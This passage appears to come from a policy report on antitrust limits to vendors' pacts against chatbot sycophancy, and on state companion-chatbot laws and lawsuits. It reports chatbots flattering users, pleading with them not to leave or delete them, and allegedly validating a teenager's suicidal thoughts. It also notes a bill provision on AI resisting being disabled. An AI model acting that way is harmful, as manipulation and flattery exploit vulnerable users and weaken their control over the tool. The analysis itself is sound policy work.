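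Google's import tools also provide a natural experiment on memory. They began to reach Americans on March 26, 2026, but Google didn't announce them in the United Kingdom until April 29, according to PPC Land. If the rate at which ChatGPT users moved to Gemini rose more in the United States than in Britain during those five weeks, some users had probably stayed with ChatGPT to avoid losing its memory of them. The test would be most useful if it separated people who used ChatGPT for work from people who confided in it, since a developer that cuts flattery is more likely to lose the second group.

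## Whether antitrust law allows vendors to agree on restraint

A developer whose users can easily switch would be less likely to lose them if its rivals held back too, but agreeing on this with rivals may break the law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors even when they don't involve price, because companies also compete on quality. Quality matters especially for chatbots, since most people pay nothing for one and choose it for what it is like to use. If OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to make their models less flattering, people who enjoy flattery would have fewer places to find it, just as shoppers would find fewer bargains if the biggest shops in town fixed their prices.

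The vendors could reply that a less flattering chatbot is a better one, but a judge would then ask why they needed an agreement. If users prefer candor, a vendor can win them by offering it without its rivals' cooperation, but if they prefer flattery, the agreement denies them something they want. The main commercial argument for shared restraint is that a vendor loses users by holding back alone, so vendors who make it come close to admitting that the agreement reduces competition.

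### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court first asks whether the companies agreed. A developer that drops romantic role-play on its own doesn't violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The rivals can lawfully follow, as long as each decides for itself. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer could therefore lawfully hold back first, announce it and wait for rivals to do the same.

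Public announcements still carry some risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four paying subscribers filed on September 18, 2026. They accuse the four companies, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), of agreeing to slow AI development. Their main evidence is an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and same-day replies from the other three companies' leaders approving of it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. If a court treats such replies as an agreement, developers will have to be careful even about praising one another's restraint.

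If there was an agreement, the court asks what kind it was. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, and the companies must then show a benefit. Even if they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

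In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court limited what counts as a benefit. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client who hadn't yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favor of competition, which the justices expected to improve quality and safety as well as price. An industry that believes competition is harmful has to persuade Congress. Chatbot vendors therefore can't defend a pact by arguing that competition makes chatbots addictive, even if Ichihashi and Kim's model supports that argument.

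Vendors may argue that an agreement makes competition work better. In *California Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a dentists' association that restricted how its members advertised discounts and quality. The Court sent the case back for closer analysis because patients can't easily check such claims and might choose better without misleading ads. Similarly, people who download a companion app can't tell how it will handle a goodbye until they try to leave. An agreement to disclose or drop hidden features should therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to make apps less warm.

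### Advertising limits, smog devices and electrical pipes

American broadcasters once had an agreement much like a pact on engagement. The National Association of Broadcasters' television code limited commercial minutes per hour and the number of interruptions. It also barred stations from advertising two products in one commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that these rules restricted the supply of advertising time. In 1982 a federal judge held that the rule on multiple products was illegal per se, because it made some advertisers buy more time than they wanted. He left the limits on minutes and interruptions for trial. The association settled before then and gave up all these rules, so no court decided whether the benefit to viewers could justify them.

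Advertisers were the broadcasters' paying customers, and the same is true for chatbots that earn money from ads. An agreement to shorten conversations would reduce the space for ads, so advertisers could object even if users were better off.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete on devices that reduce smog. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. According to the government, they had also agreed to install the devices only on common dates, so that none of them would get ahead. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The case suggests that any common standard for chatbots might slow down the developer that wanted to go furthest. A pact to cut flattery by 10% and no more would be bad for users and hard to defend.

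Product standards are usually lawful, but companies can abuse them. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest steel-pipe maker was not immune from an antitrust suit over this recruitment. The Court said that a standard is in effect an agreement not to make or buy certain products, but that standards can help buyers when fair procedures keep interested companies from controlling the result. If large vendors wrote a companion standard by themselves, a start-up that couldn't meet it would have a similar complaint.

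### European law

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that the prohibition covers foreign companies with customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and private claims can cost even more.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

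- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Each restriction is necessary to achieve it.
- The companies still face substantial competition.

The European Commission applied these conditions to washing machines in its 1999 CECED decision. Manufacturers and importers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop selling the least energy-efficient models. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because some buyers wanted those cheaper machines. But it exempted the agreement because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, typically within 9 to 40 months, and because it estimated the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The manufacturers could also still compete on price and other features.

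This is the most encouraging precedent for shared restraint, since the companies withdrew a product that people were buying. But an electricity bill is much easier to measure than the harm flattery does, so vendors would need better evidence than a one-time survey of lonely users.

Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler developed a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission treated this as a cartel, although the companies hadn't fixed any prices, and fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. Chatbot vendors could similarly share a test for sycophancy but not agree on how well each model should score.

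The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. A common standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets these conditions:

- Any interested competitor can help develop it, through a transparent process.
- Companies are free not to join.
- Members are free to go further than the standard requires.
- They exchange no more sensitive commercial information than necessary.
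- Companies that didn't help develop it can adopt it later on fair terms.
- It doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share is at most 20%.

The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, animal welfare and healthier food. They don't mention emotional dependence on software, but a vendor could reasonably compare a less manipulative chatbot to healthier food.

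### Research on cooperation between AI developers

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, including information exchange, common standards and a promise to help a rival that is close to building advanced AI. They concluded that companies can avoid serious legal trouble by structuring their cooperation carefully. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, later discussed joint safety tests, incident reports, shared computing power and agreed pauses in development under American law. Both works mainly concern the safety of advanced AI, so their conclusions need some adjustment for companionship.

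Felstead's analysis of pauses is the most useful part for this purpose, because a pause and a pact on warmth both require companies to withhold something customers want. He compares three versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on models that fail a test for dangerous abilities:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement.
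2. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
3. The developers sign a formal agreement with one another. A court might treat this as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

An auditor for chatbots could avoid the problem in the second version. If a vendor that failed a test for manipulation lost only its own certificate, the result wouldn't restrict anyone else.

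Felstead also points out that the commitment, verification and penalties that make a pause effective help to prove that the companies had an agreement. Similarly, a promise to hold back only if a rival does too could get vendors out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it would be a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement.

### Six agreements in order of risk

No court appears to have ruled on an agreement about chatbots' warmth. The ranking below is an inference from the cases above, and the details of a real agreement could change it.

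| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint lobbying for a law | Very low | American law protects competitors who petition the government together |
| Shared research and benchmarks | Low | Each vendor remains free to design its chatbot as it likes |
| Joint disclosure | Low if public | The same published figures from every vendor help users compare |
| Voluntary standard with outside certification | Moderate | It can inform users but can also exclude rivals |
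| Pact limited to minors | Moderate to high | The justification is strong, but vendors still agree to withhold a product |
| Pact to drop romantic personas | High | Competitors agree to stop selling something that adults want |

The protection for lobbying comes from *Noerr* (1961), in which the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers. It covers a genuine request for a law, but not a side agreement to stop selling AI companions until the law passes.

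Sharing figures privately is riskier for vendors than publishing them. If OpenAI told Google how many users it had lost by cutting flattery, Google would learn how much it could gain by keeping flattery in its own product, and the two could coordinate more easily. An outside body could collect the figures and publish only what users need.

Antitrust law has no general exception for agreements that protect children, so a pact limited to minors would still be subject to it. Where a law already bans sexual role-play with minors, vendors give up no lawful business by agreeing not to offer it. An agreement to end all open-ended chat for minors, as Character.AI did alone, would restrict much more. Vendors could reduce the antitrust risk by making the promise to state governments instead of to one another. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies accepted limits on marketing to young people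 in a settlement with the states, and a federal appeals court later held that the settlement was immune from a cigarette wholesaler's antitrust suit.

### A pact to drop romantic personas

Suppose the vendors of Grok, Replika and several other chatbots sign a contract to stop offering romantic personas to adults. An American court would easily find an agreement and would then have to choose between the two standards. The vendors would argue that the contract is a safety rule for one feature, since they would all still sell chatbots. The plaintiffs would have the better argument, which is that the contract limits output because companies that had competed to sell romantic role-play agreed to sell none. Their case would be especially strong if the court treated romantic companions as a separate market.

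The pact would also be risky for a vendor that doesn't sell romance. OpenAI was free to decide on its own to shelve its plans for erotic chat. But if it promised Replika not to revive them, it would be a potential competitor agreeing to stay out of Replika's market.

The vendors might still persuade the court to use the rule of reason. Subscribers could then easily show harm, because they would have lost a product they were paying for. The vendors would answer that romantic companions make some users dependent, but *Professional Engineers* makes that a weak defense. They would do better to argue that people sign up without understanding the risk. Even then they would probably lose, because the subscribers could reply that a warning or a cooling-off period would deal with that problem and leave adults free to choose.

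The vendors' chances in Europe would be somewhat better, though still poor. The pact would restrict competition under Article 101(1), so they would need the exemption in Article 101(3). In an invented example, a million users each lose $4 a month in enjoyment, or $4 million in total. If 100,000 of them also avoid harm worth $30 a month each, the benefit is only $3 million, and consumers as a group are worse off. At $50 each, the benefit is $5 million, and the vendors might meet the condition that consumers receive a fair share. Nobody has measured the real amounts. Even with good figures, the vendors would also have to show that nothing milder than a complete ban would work and that enough competition remained.

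Losing a private antitrust suit in the United States could be very expensive, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their damages. If five million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one member of the agreement, and federal antitrust law would give that member no right to make the others pay their share. Free users would have a harder time claiming damages, since they haven't paid anything.

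### A certified standard against pleas not to leave

Suppose that researchers, consumer groups and vendors develop a standard for how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes. A certified chatbot may not claim to be hurt, ignore the goodbye or hint at a secret to keep the user talking. An independent laboratory tests each product with a few hundred goodbyes and awards a label. Any vendor can apply, leave the program or adopt stricter rules, and a vendor without the label can still sell its chatbot.

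Vendors that adopt the standard have arguably made an agreement, but not one that courts would usually condemn per se. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would have to show that the agreement harmed competition. That would be hard, because most of the pleas in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments made users more inclined to quit, and ending them takes away little that people want. The vendors could also point to a benefit to competition, since the label would tell users how a companion handles goodbyes before they choose it.

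A plaintiff might propose a less restrictive alternative, such as publishing each app's test results without telling vendors what to change. The standard's supporters could respond that few people read test results, whereas a label is easy to understand. They could strengthen this argument by publishing the results too.

In Europe, the vendors would try to meet the conditions in the 2023 guidelines. If OpenAI joined, they probably couldn't meet the last condition by staying under 20% of the market, since ChatGPT's share alone is well above that. But they would still meet it if the standard didn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The main cost would be the testing fee, which should be low enough for a start-up to pay.

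The legal risk would grow if the members tried to punish outsiders. If Apple and Google agreed with the members to remove uncertified companion apps from their app stores, vendors would have to meet the previously voluntary standard to reach most customers. A rejected vendor could then claim that its competitors had organized a boycott.

### Guidance and proposed exemptions in 2026

American companies have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they had a few years ago. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on the subject in 2000. According to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, these included "safety zones" for types of collaboration that the agencies wouldn't challenge. The agencies withdrew their safe harbors for sharing information in 2023, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.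 They withdrew the rest of the guidance on December 11, 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies said the guidelines failed to account for new technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes.

Withdrawing the guidelines didn't make any agreement illegal. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies cautioned against reading the withdrawal as a change in how they examine collaborations. But vendors now have to work out the legal risk from statutes and old cases, which is expensive and leaves more room for doubt.

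On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for safe harbors for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wanted the agencies to restore the old safe harbor for collaborators with up to 20% of a market. It also wanted them to confirm that they would judge open, nondiscriminatory safety standards under the rule of reason. That confirmation would help a certified standard for companions more than the safe harbor would, because any agreement that included ChatGPT would probably exceed the 20% limit. The Mercatus Center suggested that the agencies ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A pact to drop personas looks risky under that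 test, though shared benchmarks look safe.

Vendors can get some protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that limit would reduce the award from $360 million to $120 million. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could protect a joint study of sycophancy but not an agreement to act on the results.

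Congress is considering a broader exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let AI companies share information about six kinds of security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit a model because of such a risk, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill.

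The Schiff-Banks bill would do little for vendors who want to agree on limits to companionship. Its list covers theft by hostile countries, weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorized access. The "loss of control" provision is plainly about AI that escapes oversight. Because it includes AI that reduces a user's ability to "disable, or terminate" it, a lawyer might argue that the provision covers a companion that begs its user not to delete it. A vendor would be reckless to rely on that argument.

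An older exemption is a better model. In 1990 Congress gave the television industry three years to develop voluntary guidelines on violence without fear of antitrust suits, though the exemption didn't cover boycotts. The three big networks published joint standards in 1992. A similar law for chatbots could let vendors agree on limits to emotional manipulation, expire after a few years and leave each vendor free to reject the limits.

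Political support for any exemption looks weak. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss slowing down. Days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson had opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines in 2024, so he may still support new ones. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

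The president has encouraged voluntary cooperation, though. At the end of September, technology leaders met at the White House and signed an accord to police themselves, which Trump called "morally" binding (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). His encouragement probably offers no legal protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't defend price fixing by showing that government officials had known about and approved it, because Congress hadn't authorized the arrangement.

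### Whether vendors exaggerate the legal risk

Some people think vendors already have enough freedom to cooperate. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in AI safety. The antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

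Competitors do cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and several vendors sent people to the Stanford workshop on companions, so antitrust law evidently didn't stop them from discussing the problem.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust concerns do deter AI developers from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for AI safety whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities. Employees of leading developers also often say in private that their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation. The article's writers helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, so they have a stake in the argument, but the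 director's testimony is specific and hard to dismiss. They acknowledge that rivalry is another reason companies don't cooperate.

Much of their case depends on speed. Researchers who discover a security flaw may need to warn a rival within days, while the Justice Department often takes months to review a proposed agreement. The delay matters less for companionship, because a standard on how chatbots say goodbye could wait for review.

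Critics worry about what companies would do with an exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said he would never let the most powerful companies in history collaborate without antitrust limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts cited a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition.

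Chatbot vendors could use an agreement on restraint to limit competition in at least two ways. They could agree on safeguards that only large companies can afford. An age-checking system with a fixed cost of $2 million a year would cost a vendor with a billion users a fifth of a cent per user, but it would cost a start-up with 100,000 users $20 per user. Companies that earn little from free users might also all save money by agreeing to make their chatbots less engaging. Users would get a worse free product, and the companies could describe the change as protection against dependence.

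Regulators could guard against both by insisting that an agreement be public, open to small vendors and limited to features that outsiders can test. Vendors could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific proposal. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. But a standard that bars chatbots from pleading with users not to leave is probably one of the easier proposals to get approved, so vendors that blame antitrust law for their inaction could start by submitting that proposal.

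## Whether legislation and lawsuits can restrain every vendor at once

Vendors that can't safely make a pact could still hold back together if a law required it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a vendor earns 3 more by pushing engagement, whatever its rival does. If pushing also carries an expected penalty of more than 3, the vendor does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so it no longer has to trust its rival to hold back too.

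A large penalty can deter violations even if the state rarely imposes it. New York's newest chatbot law allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation, while Character.AI earned about 44 cents per user in August 2026. If each violation brought in an extra 44 cents, the maximum fine would outweigh the gain even if the state caught only one violation in 50,000.

But a law that binds only some vendors can leave them worse off than no law would. If it binds only vendor A, A earns 5 and its rival earns 13, whereas each earns 8 with no law.

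Large companies therefore have a reason to support rules that cover everyone. As the lawyer Kandi Parsons explains in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), companies that spend money on protections generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI backed one of those bills, SB 1119, in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary doesn't mention competition, but OpenAI had just launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many of the same protections, so the law would probably cost OpenAI less than it would cost a rival without them.

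OpenAI hasn't always supported such rules. Its lobbyists opposed a similar bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Shortly before SB 1119 passed, legislators also narrowed the situations in which families could sue, Gizmodo reports, though it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved.

### The first companion laws

New York's first AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires a companion to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The vendor must also tell users they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a vendor that doesn't comply, according to Mondaq.

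California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has a similar rule on self-harm. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was. For users known to be minors, the vendor must send a reminder every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

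Neither law would change competition for adult users much. A companion chatbot could still tell a 30-year-old that it will be heartbroken if she logs off, as long as it has reminded her that it is software.

### The laws of 2026

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Many copied SB 243. They typically require disclosures and crisis referrals, bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and add protections for minors. California and New York passed stricter laws in the autumn.

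California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots for users under 18 must by default not remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17, and must not send push notifications. They must also stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

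The law also covers what the chatbot tells a child. Vendors must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

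The last item makes SB 1119 one of the few laws to address sycophancy directly. An earlier version defined sycophancy as validating users for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. Industry groups called that definition subjective, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The final wording is still vague, but a prosecutor can judge a reply by reading it in context, without having to show that it increased engagement.

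SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward users known to be minors without setting a separate start date for the deletion, so those duties presumably end on January 1, 2027, six months before the new ones begin.

New York's chatbot law, signed on October 28, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans twelve categories of features for minors. These include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A court could order a vendor to pay damages, shut down its chatbot or destroy data, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

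The New York ban also covers anyone whose age the vendor hasn't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Vendors must therefore give the restrained version to adults who refuse an age check. California lets vendors choose between determining users' ages and giving everyone most of the protections for children. Both laws could make restraint the default for some adults, but neither limits how clingy a companion can be with adults who pass the age check.

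### Whether the laws cover general assistants

People confide in ChatGPT as well as in Replika, so a law limited to companion apps would leave out much of the market. The legal definitions differ a lot.

| Law | What makes a chatbot a companion | Whether ChatGPT is covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | It simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and discussing personal matters | Doubtful |
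| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | It gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Probably |
| New York, 2026 | It gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language | Almost certainly |

The first definition, in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies for this exclusion because few of its messages concern relationships. A companion app might also fall outside the definition if it stopped asking unprompted questions, because the definition covers only chatbots that meet all three of its conditions.

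California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, so marketing matters less. The Assembly committee considers ChatGPT and Gemini possible companion chatbots, and TechNet, an industry group that objected to SB 1119, agrees that the definition covers general-purpose systems. JCOTS notes warnings that the exemptions could still apply to mainstream vendors. But the productivity exemption covers only a bot "used only for" such purposes, which a vendor would find hard to claim for an assistant that also discusses divorces.

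New York's 2026 law exempts a customer-service or research tool only if it can't discuss other topics. The law should therefore cover nearly every general assistant, which makes it the best of the three at treating competitors equally.

### Federal regulators and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into AI companions covers general assistants as well as Character.AI, but it only gathers information and doesn't require companies to change their products. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency also sent subpoenas to both companies in October 2026, amid wider concern about the most advanced models.

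In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. In December, 42 attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Replika. The Assembly committee quotes the letter as calling sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. The attorneys general wanted companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, keep revenue goals out of safety decisions, and publish statistics on complaints. Their demands on sycophancy covered adults as well as children. The letter creates no new duty, but it warns vendors that excessive flattery might lead to a consumer-protection suit.

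Congress had enacted no chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification for all users. The SAFE BOTs Act would set milder rules for minors, fund no new protections for adults, and stop states from passing laws on the same matters. It would also order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The CHATBOT Act is about advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional license. None of the four bills would limit how much a chatbot flatters a verified adult.

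### Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google

Lawsuits can reach any vendor, however a legislature defines a companion. OpenAI had faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. In another case, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 23-year-old Texan during a four-hour conversation before his death. A suit reported in March 2026 blames Google's Gemini for a man's suicide.

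States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, claiming they led consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. Levy reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The families' claims are still allegations, and the states' suits are only months old.

Even so, the lawsuits seem to have changed what vendors offer. After Raine's family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The threat of a lawsuit is also the main legal pressure on vendors to be careful with adult users.

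Liability works best against severe harms that a family can trace to one product. Someone who spends two lonely years with a flattering chatbot has little to show a court, even if millions of people are in the same position. Lawsuits also deter small vendors less, because a company with $2 million can't lose more than that, whatever a jury awards. A start-up might therefore keep features that OpenAI's lawyers would reject.

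### Small vendors and age checks

SB 1119 requires independent audits by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI took in $5.3 million in August 2026, a rate of about $64 million a year, so it would be exempt. Even a company that received all consumer spending on romantic and adult companion apps, which was $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, would be well under the limit if it had no other revenue.

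The exemption addresses start-ups' complaint that audits are disproportionately expensive for them. But it means that large general assistants will face audits while most specialized companion apps won't, even though those apps depend more on users' attachment. The law's other duties do apply to small vendors, but will restrain them only if enforced.

Restraining every vendor at once through legislation and lawsuits will be difficult. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff, and that states lack a technical agency to clarify terms such as "reasonable efforts". Deepsee.io studied 4,346 companion apps, and one investigator spending a working day on each would need about 17 years. Some vendors are also based abroad, where a state would find it harder to collect a penalty.

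Minors can also evade age checks. California will rely on an age-bracket signal that parents set up on the phone or computer, so a child who borrows an adult's phone would look like an adult. New York requires vendors to offer more than one way of checking age, including one without government identification, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York treats unchecked users as minors, so a teenager there can't get around the rules by skipping the check and has to pass as an adult.

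### Rules for adults

Some proposals would go further. One of the two Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would require vendors to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. JCOTS suggests that every chatbot limit sycophancy by default, remind all users to take breaks, and let them leave or delete an account without obstruction. Adults could turn on romantic features after creating an account.

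China's internet regulator also proposed rules for adults in December 2025, in its draft *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. The draft would bar providers from aiming to replace users' social contact or make users dependent. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind people after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The final rules could differ. The draft covered services offered to the public in mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so it would do little to restrain ChatGPT's competitors elsewhere.

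American states that want to protect adults face two legal obstacles: federal opposition and the First Amendment. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, and JCOTS cites that exception as a reason several states concentrated on minors. The First Amendment protects free speech and, to some extent, the right to hear what others say.

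Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally affirmed that social networks' choices about what to show are protected even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the choices itself. The judge in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense before the parties settled. The Assembly committee's staff conclude that a state may restrict AI that operates on its own.

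The committee also cites scholars who think AI output may express human views if a small group carefully shapes it. That could give a developer such as Anthropic, which writes down how its model should behave, a stronger free speech claim than a vendor whose model learned to flatter from users' ratings. Limits on notifications are probably easier to defend than a ban on excessive praise, because a court can apply them without judging what the chatbot said.

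### Objections on behalf of users

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that many bills copy methods that failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Nearly 100 state bills could also produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects children poorly.

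Adults may also object to age checks. Under New York's new law, a woman who wants to talk to a chatbot about her marriage must let its vendor check her age or accept a version designed to be safe for children. The law requires vendors to delete the age data afterward, but she may not trust them to do it.

Broader limits could take away something people value. Research quoted by the Assembly committee describes AI companions as a comfort to people who are ill, under stress or short of human support, many of whom know they are talking to software. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance might lead a cautious vendor to make its chatbot cold toward these people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill on minors partly because it could have led to an unintended total ban, and a badly written law for adults could do the same.

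This is a strong argument against banning affection or romance for adults, but not against banning pleas to stay. JCOTS's proposal to let adults turn on intimate features would answer much of the objection. But vendors could still compete for the adults who did so, and a developer that refused to offer romance could lose those users.

### Enforcement data

The first official figures may not show much. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companion vendors to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but doesn't let them include other information, such as how many users they have. If one vendor reports 10,000 referrals and another 1,000, the first may have more users, more users in distress or better detection.

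New York's law creates a website for complaints, and California's attorney general must set up a reporting system by 2028. Complaints would help investigators choose targets, but users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it. California's audit reports will be confidential, though vendors must publish summaries.

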